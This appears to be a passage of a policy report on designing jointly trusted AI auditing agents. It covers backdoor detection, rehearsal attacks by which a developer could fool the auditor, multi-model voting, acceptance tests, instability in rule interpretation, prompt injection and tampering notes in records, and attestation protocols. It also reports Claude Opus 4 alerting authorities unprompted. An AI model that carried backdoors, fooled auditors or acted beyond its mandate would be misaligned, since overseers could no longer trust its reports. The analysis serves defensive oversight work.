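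Researchers can find some backdoors in small models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and output in the way triggers do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

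The scanner works best when a backdoor's trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor in an auditing agent probably would not do that. It might only make the agent close a file and move on, as it routinely does.

Another method uses a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The researchers then check where the two models' activations still differ on 5,180 other prompts. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger tend to stand out, which gives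 the examiner a hint of what to look for.

The hint's quality depends on the trigger. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts were ranked first, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to Harry Potter enthusiasts, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor that responds to a literal code word, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to triggers, which probably made the task easier. Someone trying to fool an audit would presumably choose an arbitrary string with no related subjects.

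*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that a model's weights can reveal a backdoor trigger after fine-tuning. But *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that recovering the trigger was hard even in simple test models. It also reports that crude backdoors often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it, so ordinary quality checks should catch some of them.

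*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a multi-year programme by the US intelligence community's research agency. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find a backdoor's trigger did better but took far more computing power. The programme found no way to be sure that a backdoor had been completely removed, and the report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

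A public contest in 2026 came closer to the scale of a capable auditing agent. The trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged anyone to find the triggers. Contestants had the complete weights and could query the models and read their activations, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays that three people fully solved one model and nobody fully solved the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes some progress with the weights after prompting and activations had led nowhere. Contestants mostly had far less computing power than a government would, but they knew that each model had a backdoor.

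Some of the difficulty of examining a model may be permanent. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in one class of networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that examiners cannot reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The trainer picks a secret vector z and generates the network's random first layer so that, for any input x, the inputs x and x + z produce almost the same output. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the best possible test for distinguishing a backdoored network from one without a backdoor has an advantage over random guessing of only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly find comparable pairs of inputs without z.

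The theorem requires a first layer that stays random, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances very much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. Language models learn their first layer, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that covers some language models, but it needs cryptographic tools that are still far from practical.

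The two sides could also have an AI agent question the candidate model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. A stronger investigator might do better. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the figures don't measure how often the agent would accuse an honest model.

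The examiners need only a good enough reason to reject the model, or a way to notice when the backdoor activates, so they do not have to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that used a model's activations to identify the onset of bad behaviour almost perfectly in purpose-built test models. The two sides could add such a detector to the scaffold. They can also reduce the risk by choosing a model that an unconnected company released before anybody proposed the audit, rather than one that either side trained for it.

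### Open weights and rehearsal

If the agent runs on an open-weight model, both sides can do all of this examination privately, without revealing what worries them. But the developer, unlike the overseer, also has access to the real records, so it can run the whole audit in advance on its own copy of the agent and keep changing the records until the agent finds nothing.

If each change had a 1% chance of fooling the agent, a developer that tried 300 changes would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that worked. The more completely the signed configuration fixes the agent's settings, the more confident the developer can be that the same change will fool the agent again during the actual audit.

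This can happen without a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. A host in the Los Alamos procedure can also practise on copies of the instrument, but a plutonium detector measures a few physical quantities, while an auditing agent reads any text the developer writes.

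Random selection could help here too. The two sides could approve five open-weight models, have the developer hand over a hash of its records, and only then draw the model that will run. A trick that fools only one of the five would succeed 20% of the time, but the draw gives no protection against a trick that fools all five, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that ways of evading one model can transfer to others.

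### Closed models and the five-model vote

With a closed model, the developer has no copy to practise on or examine, and it may suspect that the model will leak its secrets. A commenter on the auditor-in-a-box post argued that only one side, such as the regulator, may need to trust the model. If the agent can answer only YES or NO, even a malicious model can release at most one bit per run. That limit is reassuring for most secrets, but one bit is enough for a leak by false alarm.

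Supervised access, similar to the chemical weapons rule, is a possible compromise. The model's owner would keep the weights, and the developer's experts would spend some days questioning the model at a neutral site. Capping the number of questions would do little to prevent rehearsal, since a few hundred attempts may be enough. It would help more to log the experts' questions and forbid them from bringing the developer's records.

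The same reader proposed another solution. Five auditing start-ups from five countries would each supply a model, and a gate would pass on only what a majority of the models reported. One rigged model could no longer leak a secret this way, because two others would have to raise the same alarm.

If each model has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the probability that three or more of the five are compromised is

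10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9%.

That is less than a tenth of the risk from a single model, but the result depends heavily on the models being compromised independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something compromises all five at once, and that each model's total risk is still 10%. The chance of a compromised majority is then about 5%, six times as high as it would be if the risks were independent.

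The five start-ups might have a shared cause, such as all fine-tuning the same open-weight model or training on the same poisoned web pages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping data, build on common base models and use the same tests. It cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict.

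Models also tend to make the same honest mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across models, especially among accurate models and those that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

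The vote can hurt detection even when errors are independent. If each honest model notices a violation 70% of the time, at least three of five will notice it 84% of the time. But if each notices it only 30% of the time, a majority will notice it 16% of the time. The overseer would then prefer to act on a single alarm, which would detect 83% of violations. The developer would object to the false alarms and to the risk that one rigged model could again leak a secret.

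### An acceptance test with seeded violations

Neither side can read the model's behaviour from its weights, so they have to test it. Brotz suggests testing a comparison method on both unmodified and deliberately altered designs, then counting how often it judges each kind correctly. An auditing agent could similarly be tested on a mixture of seeded violations and *clean controls*, which are similar records with no violation. For the audit of training on written reasoning, one test case might be a small training project whose grader receives the reasoning. Its control would be the same project with a grader that receives only the answer. The two sides would run the complete signed configuration on each.

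If the agent finds all the violations in n independent trials, the highest miss rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This bound is about 10% for 30 trials, 4.9% for 60, and 1% for about 300. The same formula applies to false alarms, so bounding both rates at 5% takes about 60 seeded violations and 60 clean controls.

If no misses are allowed, a good agent will often fail. An agent with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of completing 60 trials without a miss. The two sides could instead run 124 trials and allow two misses, which gives the same 5% bound on the miss rate and raises that agent's chance of passing to 55%.

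The bound holds only for violations like those in the test. Sixty trials made from six versions each of ten basic violations may give little more evidence than ten independent trials, which would support a bound of only 26%. A real developer would also choose its violation rather than draw it at random from the testers' collection, and if it has been able to rehearse, it will choose whatever the agent is worst at finding. The overseer should therefore let a team of specialists practise against the agent for as long as the developer could, and include their best attempts in the test.

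Allowing retries after a failed test makes an agent more likely to pass by luck. An agent with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing a single 60-trial test, but if its sponsor may try ten times, the chance of at least one pass is about 38%. Every attempt should count toward the result, and each should use fresh cases, or the sponsor will end up tuning the agent to the old ones.

The controls have to be clean, which is hard to ensure. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) reviewed an AI auditor's alarms on supposedly clean results and data and found that some pointed to real defects he had introduced by accident. Test records also have to resemble the developer's real ones, which the overseer has never seen. Arms inspectors face a similar problem when only the host can supply test objects. The developer might provide an old, harmless project, to which the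 overseer's specialists would add violations.

Even if an agent passes, many or most of its alarms may be false. Suppose it misses 5% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean audits. If one developer in 20 has broken the rule, half of its alarms will be false.

### How well AI auditors have done

To pass such a test, an agent would have to do much better than most auditors in recent experiments. The table gives the share of planted or known problems that auditors flagged and the share of clean items they flagged by mistake. The last column divides the first rate by the second, which gives the factor by which an alarm should raise the odds that something is wrong.

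| Material | Auditor | Detected | False alarms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research projects (Shenoy and colleagues) | People with AI help | 51% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Short Python functions (Dong) | AI, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Scientific code, original task wording (Dong) | AI, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, narrower task wording (Dong) | AI, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
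| Research data (Dong) | AI and fixed checks together | 80% | 2.9% | 28 |

The first row comes from Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. An expert at Redwood Research carried out 10 research projects honestly and made 12 sabotaged versions of them. Twenty-five people then had 90 minutes per project to judge whether it was sabotaged and, if so, how. They could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of real projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the projects such auditors flagged would be sabotaged.

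AI auditors working alone probably did somewhat better than the people, although they could not run experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked the sabotaged project higher 74% and 73% of the time. They fully identified 26% and 32% of the 33 planted problems, compared with 17% for the people. With only 22 versions to judge, these differences could be due to chance. Thirteen of the problems were not fully identified by any human or AI auditor. No auditor even partially identified a problem in the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch.

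Dong's results show how easily detection and false-alarm rates change. Reading each Python function once caught 10.7% of defects, and reading it eight times caught 30.0%, with more false alarms. In the scientific code, narrowing the task description roughly halved the false alarms but also lost some detections. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the exact configuration that produced it. The developer and overseer should take both rates from their own test, not from a published benchmark.

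The research data were the exception because the fixed checks and the AI flagged partly different items, which is relevant to auditing agents. Of the 140 faulty items, the fixed checks alone flagged 92, the AI flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112. A separate study of reported results showed the same pattern more sharply. The fixed checks caught all 49 faults of the kind they were written for and none of 25 others, while the AI flagged 23 of those 25.

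This combination could suit the question about written reasoning, with a script checking the expected fields and the agent looking for other routes. But a researcher who wanted to measure the auditor introduced the faults in Dong's data. A developer, like Redwood's saboteur, would have had time to practise. Rowstron's trial did not involve such an opponent either.

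## Writing the agent's instructions

An agent can pass its acceptance test and still interpret its instructions differently from one of the sides that signed them. The hash of the system prompt guarantees that the wording stays the same, but the model has to apply that wording to records neither side anticipated when signing.

### How much verdicts vary

Most of the evidence comes from models that judge whether a text complies with a rule. An auditing agent does something similar when it decides whether a log entry counts as a violation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from a list of principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and had five open-weight models apply each rule to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed about more than half of the conversations.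 An audit question would be more concrete than most of these rules, which include showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", so it should cause less disagreement. But all five models also read the rules broadly on average, some much more so than others, so when the developer and overseer choose a model, they also choose how broadly it will read the mandate.

Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning can change a model's answer too. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine phrasings each. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine phrasings. The models were old or small, they had to answer without reasoning first, and one phrasing had a double negative that also confuses people. Sensitivity to wording still matters for an audit because someone with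 an interest in the outcome could reword the question until the model gives the answer they want ("prompt shopping").

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested newer models with tighter controls. They wrote each of 12 criteria for judging support conversations in four ways: as a plain requirement, as an equivalent negated sentence, with a condition, and with an equivalent exception. Six inexpensive models gave different verdicts on two equivalent versions in 11% to 15% of cases. In one case, a model correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, then judged that the counsellor had broken a rule against finishing without a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, which is stronger and also reasoned before answering, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of the constructed cases, although nearly a tenth of its verdicts were missing.

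A strong model may therefore avoid most such slips, but it still has to choose between reasonable readings. In 36 of Han and Kim's cases, a literal reading of the rule gave a different verdict from the one its writer intended. The six models gave the literal verdict between 43% and 92% of the time. Models from different companies also agreed less when the criteria were in Korean than in English (0.687 against 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two states that negotiate in two languages should sign one version as the authoritative text.

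Adding rules to a model's instructions changes how it applies the ones already there. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models up to 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification for its own models, separately and together. A model's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some increase is unsurprising, because one mistakenly flagged violation among 57 separate verdicts is enough for a contradiction. But the shift was almost always towards leniency. For example, all six models enforced a rule against pursuing objectives other than the assigned ones less often when it appeared among the others. Making the models rule on each item before giving an overall verdict helped three of them and made two worse. A long mandate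 might therefore produce a lenient auditor, so the overseer has reason to insist that the agent judge the main question separately.

Verdicts can also differ between runs with identical wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three now-outdated models answered 500 legal questions repeatedly and named different winners in different runs on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of them. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. Han and Kim's newer models were more consistent, with agreement between repeated runs of 0.74 to 0.97. Fixing the random seed helps a replay match the original, but when two verdicts are defensible, the seed determines which one the agent gives.

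The choice of model also affects how well the agent exercises judgement. *JusticeAxis* (2026) compares models' legal judgements with three reference answers, of which one is correct, one applies the rule too rigidly, and one relies on discretion without a basis in the law. GPT-5.6's judgements were closest to the correct answer in 94% of cases. Those of two open-weight models with around 30 billion parameters were closest to it in 55% and 34% of cases, and about two-thirds of their errors relied on discretion without a legal basis. This is a problem for a jointly accepted agent, because both sides can fully examine a model only if its weights are open. Larger open-weight models would probably do better.

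### Agreed steps or an auditor's judgement

Two kinds of accounting engagement correspond to two ways of writing a mandate. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the parties agree on each step and the accountant reports only the factual results. In an audit, according to the accounting network MGI Worldwide, the accountant plans the procedures based on an assessment of the risks and then expresses an opinion.

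The international rules for the first kind are in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), from IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. Different practitioners who perform the same procedures should get equivalent results, so the parties have to describe the procedures in terms "not subject to varying interpretations". IAASB lists "compare", "trace" and "recalculate" as verbs that may be acceptable. It warns against "significant", and against "evaluate" or "test" without details of how. The US equivalent is *AT Section 201*, from PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies. Under that standard, the parties who specify the procedures bear the risk that those procedures are insufficient for their purposes.

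In an AI audit, that risk would fall mostly on the overseer. Four possible mandates for the audit of training on written reasoning run from fixed steps to free judgement:

| Mandate | Who decides the steps | What a NO would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Search every grader input for the field that holds the reasoning | Both sides, in advance | The field never appeared |
| Read 500 random grader inputs and count those that contain reasoning in any form | Both sides, but the agent classifies each input | The agent recognised no reasoning in the sample |
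| Find out whether any grader received the reasoning, by any route | The agent, within its limits | The agent searched where it thought best and found nothing |
| Decide whether training made the reasoning less reliable | The agent, which also decides what "reliable" means | In the agent's opinion, it did not |

The first mandate needs no AI, but it misses reasoning merged into another field. The last is closest to what the overseer cares about, and Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified technical rule may fail to serve the policy behind it. But the last mandate leaves the most room for two runs to weigh the same facts differently. The third mandate, with the second as a compulsory step, is probably the best compromise. The agent should report the two results separately, because the overseer can have the sample recounted but cannot recheck an opinion that way.

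The two sides can also test for the equivalent results that IAASB demands by having several models perform the second mandate on the same invented records. If the counts differ, the step still contains a judgement that the sides have not agreed on.

### Drafting and rehearsal

Suppose the overseer first drafts the question as "Did the developer train model M on M's written reasoning?" The developer changes it to "Did any grader that scored M during reinforcement learning receive M's written reasoning?" The new version is easier to check, and also narrower. Both sides then build small invented training projects, run the complete agent on them with each version of the question, and compare its verdicts with the ones they wanted.

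The developer and overseer need to run each case many times. If the agent gives a different verdict in 10% of runs, there is a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs and a 96% chance in thirty.

He and colleagues measure how contested a case is by its entropy. If a share p_y of the readers reaches verdict y, the disagreement is

D = −Σ p_y log₂ p_y.

D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two verdicts are tied. With twelve readers, an eleven-to-one split gives 0.41. In part of their work, He and colleagues produced the twelve readers by giving one model twelve methods of interpretation from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. The two sides could do the same with their chosen model and spend their time on the cases with the highest D.

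For the running example, those cases might include the following. The agreed verdicts are only one possible outcome of the bargaining.

| Invented record | Developer's wording, read literally | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The grader received the reasoning, but its score went only to a dashboard | YES | NO |
| The grader received another model's summary of the reasoning | Unclear | YES |
| M repeated some of its reasoning in its answer, and the grader received only the answer | Unclear | NO |
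| Ordinary code lowered the reward when the reasoning was too long | Unclear | NO |
| A grader received the reasoning in a trial run whose weights the developer threw away | Unclear | NO |
| M learned to imitate an older model whose reasoning a grader had scored | NO | Separate question |

The developer and overseer could then settle the first five cases with one sentence:

> Answer YES if a score that changed M's weights during reinforcement learning depended on the content of text that M wrote before its final answer, or on a summary of that text.

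The phrase "changed M's weights" excludes the dashboard and the discarded run, and "content" excludes the penalty for length. The sentence contains no negation or exception. Han and Kim found the odds of two models disagreeing were 5.6 times as high for items with negations, conditions or exceptions as for plain requirements. A second question, answered separately, would cover imitation of older models. The overseer would learn more this way than from the sample configuration, which had the agent ignore imitation.

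The developer and overseer should add some of the contested cases to the instructions as worked examples. When Han and Kim gave the models one example that satisfied each criterion and one that violated it, agreement on negated English items rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The developer and overseer should leave the remaining cases out of the instructions and use them to test whether the wording works on cases it was not written around.

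If the question refers to an outside rule, such as a published safety pledge, the instructions should contain the version that was in force during training. Models tend to apply the current version of a law even when an older one governs the case. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), all nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old one. More reasoning did not solve the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, which got 41% of the old-law cases right at low effort and 33% at maximum effort.

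Software can do some of the redrafting. In one of He and colleagues' methods, a model is given three contested cases and proposes ten new wordings. The program keeps the wording with the least disagreement and repeats until the gains are small. Liao and colleagues use one model to amend the rules and an opposing model to look for cases the amended rules leave ambiguous. In their two best results, 17.8% and 21.4% of test cases changed from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% changed the other way. Both revised rulesets stated which rules take priority and added exemptions.

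Rewording a rule to produce agreement may also change what it requires. One of He and colleagues' original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty. The revision required it not to "promote or condone" them, which cut the average disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but a response that doesn't mention cruelty passes the revised rule and arguably fails the original. In an audit, a change like that could decide the result. The developer is better placed than the overseer to exploit it, because the developer knows what its records contain and can favour whichever wording clears them. The overseer should therefore check each revision against all the cases, including those it was not meant to affect.

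Some records will fit none of the cases, so the instructions can name a method of interpretation for them. On the five rules He and colleagues tested this way, models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no method to follow. States could borrow a method from international law. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that refuse orders that would breach a chosen treaty, considers using either the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or special rules backed by an arbitral body. A developer will usually prefer a narrow method and an overseer a broad one, but they can argue about this before anyone knows the result.

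### Questions the developer cannot see

Hidden questions stop the developer from preparing for them, but also from checking that the overseer is keeping to the agreed subject.

The simplest compromise is to agree on the categories of questions the agent may ask and hide the specific questions from the developer. For example, the developer would know that the agent may ask what graders received during reinforcement learning, but not which training runs or routes it will ask about.

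The overseer can also commit to its questions before revealing them. It writes a question q, adds a long random number r, and gives the developer Hash(q, r). When it later reveals q and r, the developer can confirm that the question has not changed. Without the random number, the developer could hash likely questions until one matched.

A late reveal on its own would only let the developer complain after the audit. It works better if both sides commit, in this order:

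1. The overseer hands over the hash of its questions.
2. The developer hands over a hash of its records.
3. The overseer reveals the questions, and the developer checks that they are within the agreed scope.
4. The agent runs on the records that match the hash.

The developer then sees every question before the agent answers it, but too late to alter the records. The overseer cannot adjust its questions to anything it learns from the handover, such as the names of folders. The method suits finished training runs better than live systems, whose records keep changing. The overseer also cannot reuse the questions, since the developer will be ready for them at the next audit. A developer that dislikes a question may withdraw, so the agreement should treat withdrawal for any reason other than scope as a failed audit.

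If the questions have to stay secret even afterwards, a model inside the enclave can check each one against a published scope and block those that fall outside it. The signed Plan for monitoring chat messages begins with such a check. But the overseer could keep rewording a forbidden question until it gets through. If the check wrongly admits 5% of forbidden questions, and the result for each wording is independent, an overseer that tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The sides should cap the number of attempts and let the developer see how many the check has rejected.

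Narrow outputs limit the harm from a question that the scope check should have caught. If the agent answers k questions, each with m permitted answers, it can reveal at most k log₂ m bits. The running example has two questions with three permitted answers each, so the agent's answers can reveal at most about 3.2 bits. Answering one such question a week for a year could reveal 82 bits, or roughly ten characters of ordinary text. That is too little to copy source code but more than enough to identify which of a dozen training methods the developer uses, so narrow outputs cannot replace the scope check.

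### Leads, doubts and tampering

An agent that reads thousands of files will come across things nobody asked about, and without instructions for handling them, the model may improvise. He et al. cite a report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities when users did something it considered egregiously immoral, although Anthropic had not explicitly programmed it to.

The PCAOB's rule for accountants is a reasonable starting point. Accountants need not look beyond the agreed procedures, but if they learn by other means of something that significantly contradicts the subject matter of the report, they should include it. In the running example, the rule would cover an engineer's message mentioning that a grader reads the reasoning, even if the agent found it while looking for something else. The rule would not cover evidence of an unrelated breach.

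Some overseers could not accept the second half of that rule. IAASB notes that the law may require accountants to report suspected illegality to an outside authority, and a regulator may have similar duties. As a compromise, the agent could put unrelated leads in an encrypted file that opens only with keys from both sides, or the sides could agree on a short list of emergencies that it must always report. Even the bare message "other matter found" could leak a secret, so the sides should count it towards the limit on what the agent may reveal.

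The instructions also have to define each answer. The PCAOB requires accountants to state what they found, for example that no shipping date in the sample fell after 31 December, and does not allow them to report that "nothing came to my attention". Similarly, the sides could define NO to mean that the agent finished the compulsory sample, read all the grader code and found no instance. YES could require the agent to identify specific log entries, which a second program inside the enclave would check. For CANNOT TELL, the agent could choose one of three reasons: missing records, conflicting evidence or an exhausted budget. This increases the possible outputs from three to five, and the maximum leak per question from 1.6 to 2.3 bits.

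If the agent breaks a question into parts, ordinary code can combine the answers. Liao and colleagues score "no" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1, and take the maximum, so the result is "yes" if any answer is "yes" and "no" only if every answer is "no". This protects the overseer from an agent that would sum up its answers too leniently, but each added part raises the chance of a false alarm. With three parts and an independent 2% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 5.9%.

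The instructions should require the agent to treat everything in the records as evidence and never as an order, to guard against prompt injection. They should also define tampering, because ordinary code now often contains harmless notes to AI coding assistants, such as a reminder to run the tests before saving a change. A note telling any AI reader to skip a certain grader should count as tampering. The agent could have a separate output, SUSPECTED TAMPERING, for text meant to steer an audit and for logs with unexplained gaps around a training run.

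Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. If the two sides also define tampering as a procedural violation, the overseer will not have to prove what any missing logs contained. The agent should still finish its work after reporting tampering. If it stopped at the first suspicion, a developer with something worse to hide could plant an obvious note and end the audit early.

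## The tools and records the agent can reach

An auditing agent learns about the developer only through its tools. When it opens a log, a program that usually runs on the developer's computers finds the file and returns the text. Remote attestation can confirm that the agreed agent ran, but not that the text it received was complete or true. If a grader received the written reasoning in one training run and the developer deletes that run's log before the audit, the agreed agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still report that no grader received it.

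Language models also tend to accept what their tools return. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tool results in which a plausible false statement replaced the true one. On average, the models repeated the falsehood in 68% of cases for web search, 40% for summaries from a helper agent, and 36% for a code executor. Even on search questions that the models had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted the false result 56% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false search results. Telling the models to verify results helped with all three tools.

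Malfunctioning tools cause similar trouble. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. A monitor that checked the tool outputs and told the agent to correct itself cut the average rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an agent that keeps receiving misleading results can do worse than one that receives no evidence. An auditing agent is poorly placed to detect false entries in the developer's logs because it has no prior knowledge of the logs to check them against.

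### The Agentic Witnessing protocol

Rowstron's prototype from April 2026, Agentic Witnessing, shows how much of this problem cryptography can solve. Its three parties, the Verifier, the Prover and the Auditor, correspond to the overseer, the developer and the auditing agent. The overseer also runs a language model on its own machine to break a broad question into true-or-false ones. The model chooses each question based on the previous answers, but never sees the agent's reasons for them.

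An audit proceeds as follows:

1. *Ticket.* The developer signs a ticket T containing a one-time random number, the time, its public key and two limits. In Rowstron's example, the overseer may ask 40 questions, and the agent may make 50 tool calls per question.
2. *Start.* The developer starts the agent in an enclave. The hardware signs a report that ties the agent's measurement and its newly made public key to the ticket, and both sides check the report.
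3. *File list.* The developer hashes every file in the collection, lists each filename with its hash, and signs the list. The hash of the list, H_files, now stands for the whole collection.
4. *Investigation.* The overseer sends a question. The agent has three tools, which read a file, list files and search the collection. Whenever a file arrives, the agent hashes it and aborts the audit if the result differs from the list.
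5. *Hash chain.* The agent and the developer each keep a running hash of their exchange. It starts as H₀ = Hash(H_files, T). After tool call qᵢ returns result aᵢ, it becomes Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ). Both sides sign it as they go. Altering one early result would change every later hash.
6. *Answer.* The agent answers True, False, Unsure or Error, and a simple filter blocks anything else. The developer countersigns the answer together with the latest hash, and the agent issues a signed certificate to the overseer.

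When the questions are finished, the agent writes a full log of what it read and why it reached each answer. It encrypts the log so that only the developer can open it. The overseer gets a copy but needs the developer's key to read it.

The protocol gives the developer more control than an overseer should accept. The developer sets both limits and, in the prototype, chooses the commercial model and supplies the account for it. It also learns each answer before the overseer gets the certificate, so it could refuse to countersign if the answer is unfavorable. The developer and overseer could specify the limits and the model in the signed configuration, and agree to treat a missing countersignature as a failed audit. The developer would still see every tool call and could often guess what the overseer was asking, but by then it could no longer change the files.

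The limits also restrict how much the agent can read. With 40 questions and 50 calls for each, it can make at most 2,000 tool calls. If every call opened a different file, the agent would read 2% of a collection of 100,000 files. It therefore depends heavily on the search tool, which in the prototype runs on the developer's side and uses an index that the developer maintains.

### Why 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits

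A dishonest overseer could try to extract secrets by asking, for example, whether the first bit of a password is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron limits this with the question budget. Forty answers, each one of four words, can form 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences, so the overseer can learn at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

The filter passes only four words, even if the overseer hides instructions in its questions and gains full control of the model, so the bound does not depend on the agent's good behaviour.

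This bound applies to only one session. A 256-bit key would take at least four sessions, or seven if the overseer used only True and False, which carry one bit each, so the developer should limit the total across all sessions. The bound also excludes any information carried by response times. If the overseer could distinguish ten different response times, each answer would carry up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 additional bits, and the limit for 40 questions would rise from 80 bits to about 213. Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

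### The trial on 21 code repositories

Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The computer's processor did not support an enclave, so Rowstron emulated both the enclave and its attestation. For reasoning, the agent used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a commercial Google model, over the internet. Anything the agent sent to the model therefore left the emulated enclave, which was harmless for public code but would not be for a developer's training records. Rowstron's design also allows a small open-weight model to run inside the enclave, but the trial did not include that version.

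For each paper, the overseer's model had to answer five questions:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
- Does it implement its cryptography correctly?

Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 questions to the agent in total. The longest needed 54, which would raise the leakage bound to 108 bits if all 54 belonged to one session.

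On the first two questions, the prototype gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron inspected the other five and thought the prototype was right about them. One repository, for instance, lacked the central components of the system in its paper. As a control, Rowstron paired each repository with a paper chosen at random from the others, and the prototype correctly answered "no" to both questions every time.

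This control was easy because the random papers described entirely different systems. The records of a developer that broke a rule would more likely differ from honest ones in a single line. In a test closer to that situation, Rowstron ran the prototype on its own code, and it correctly found that the code at the time lacked the question budget described in the draft paper.

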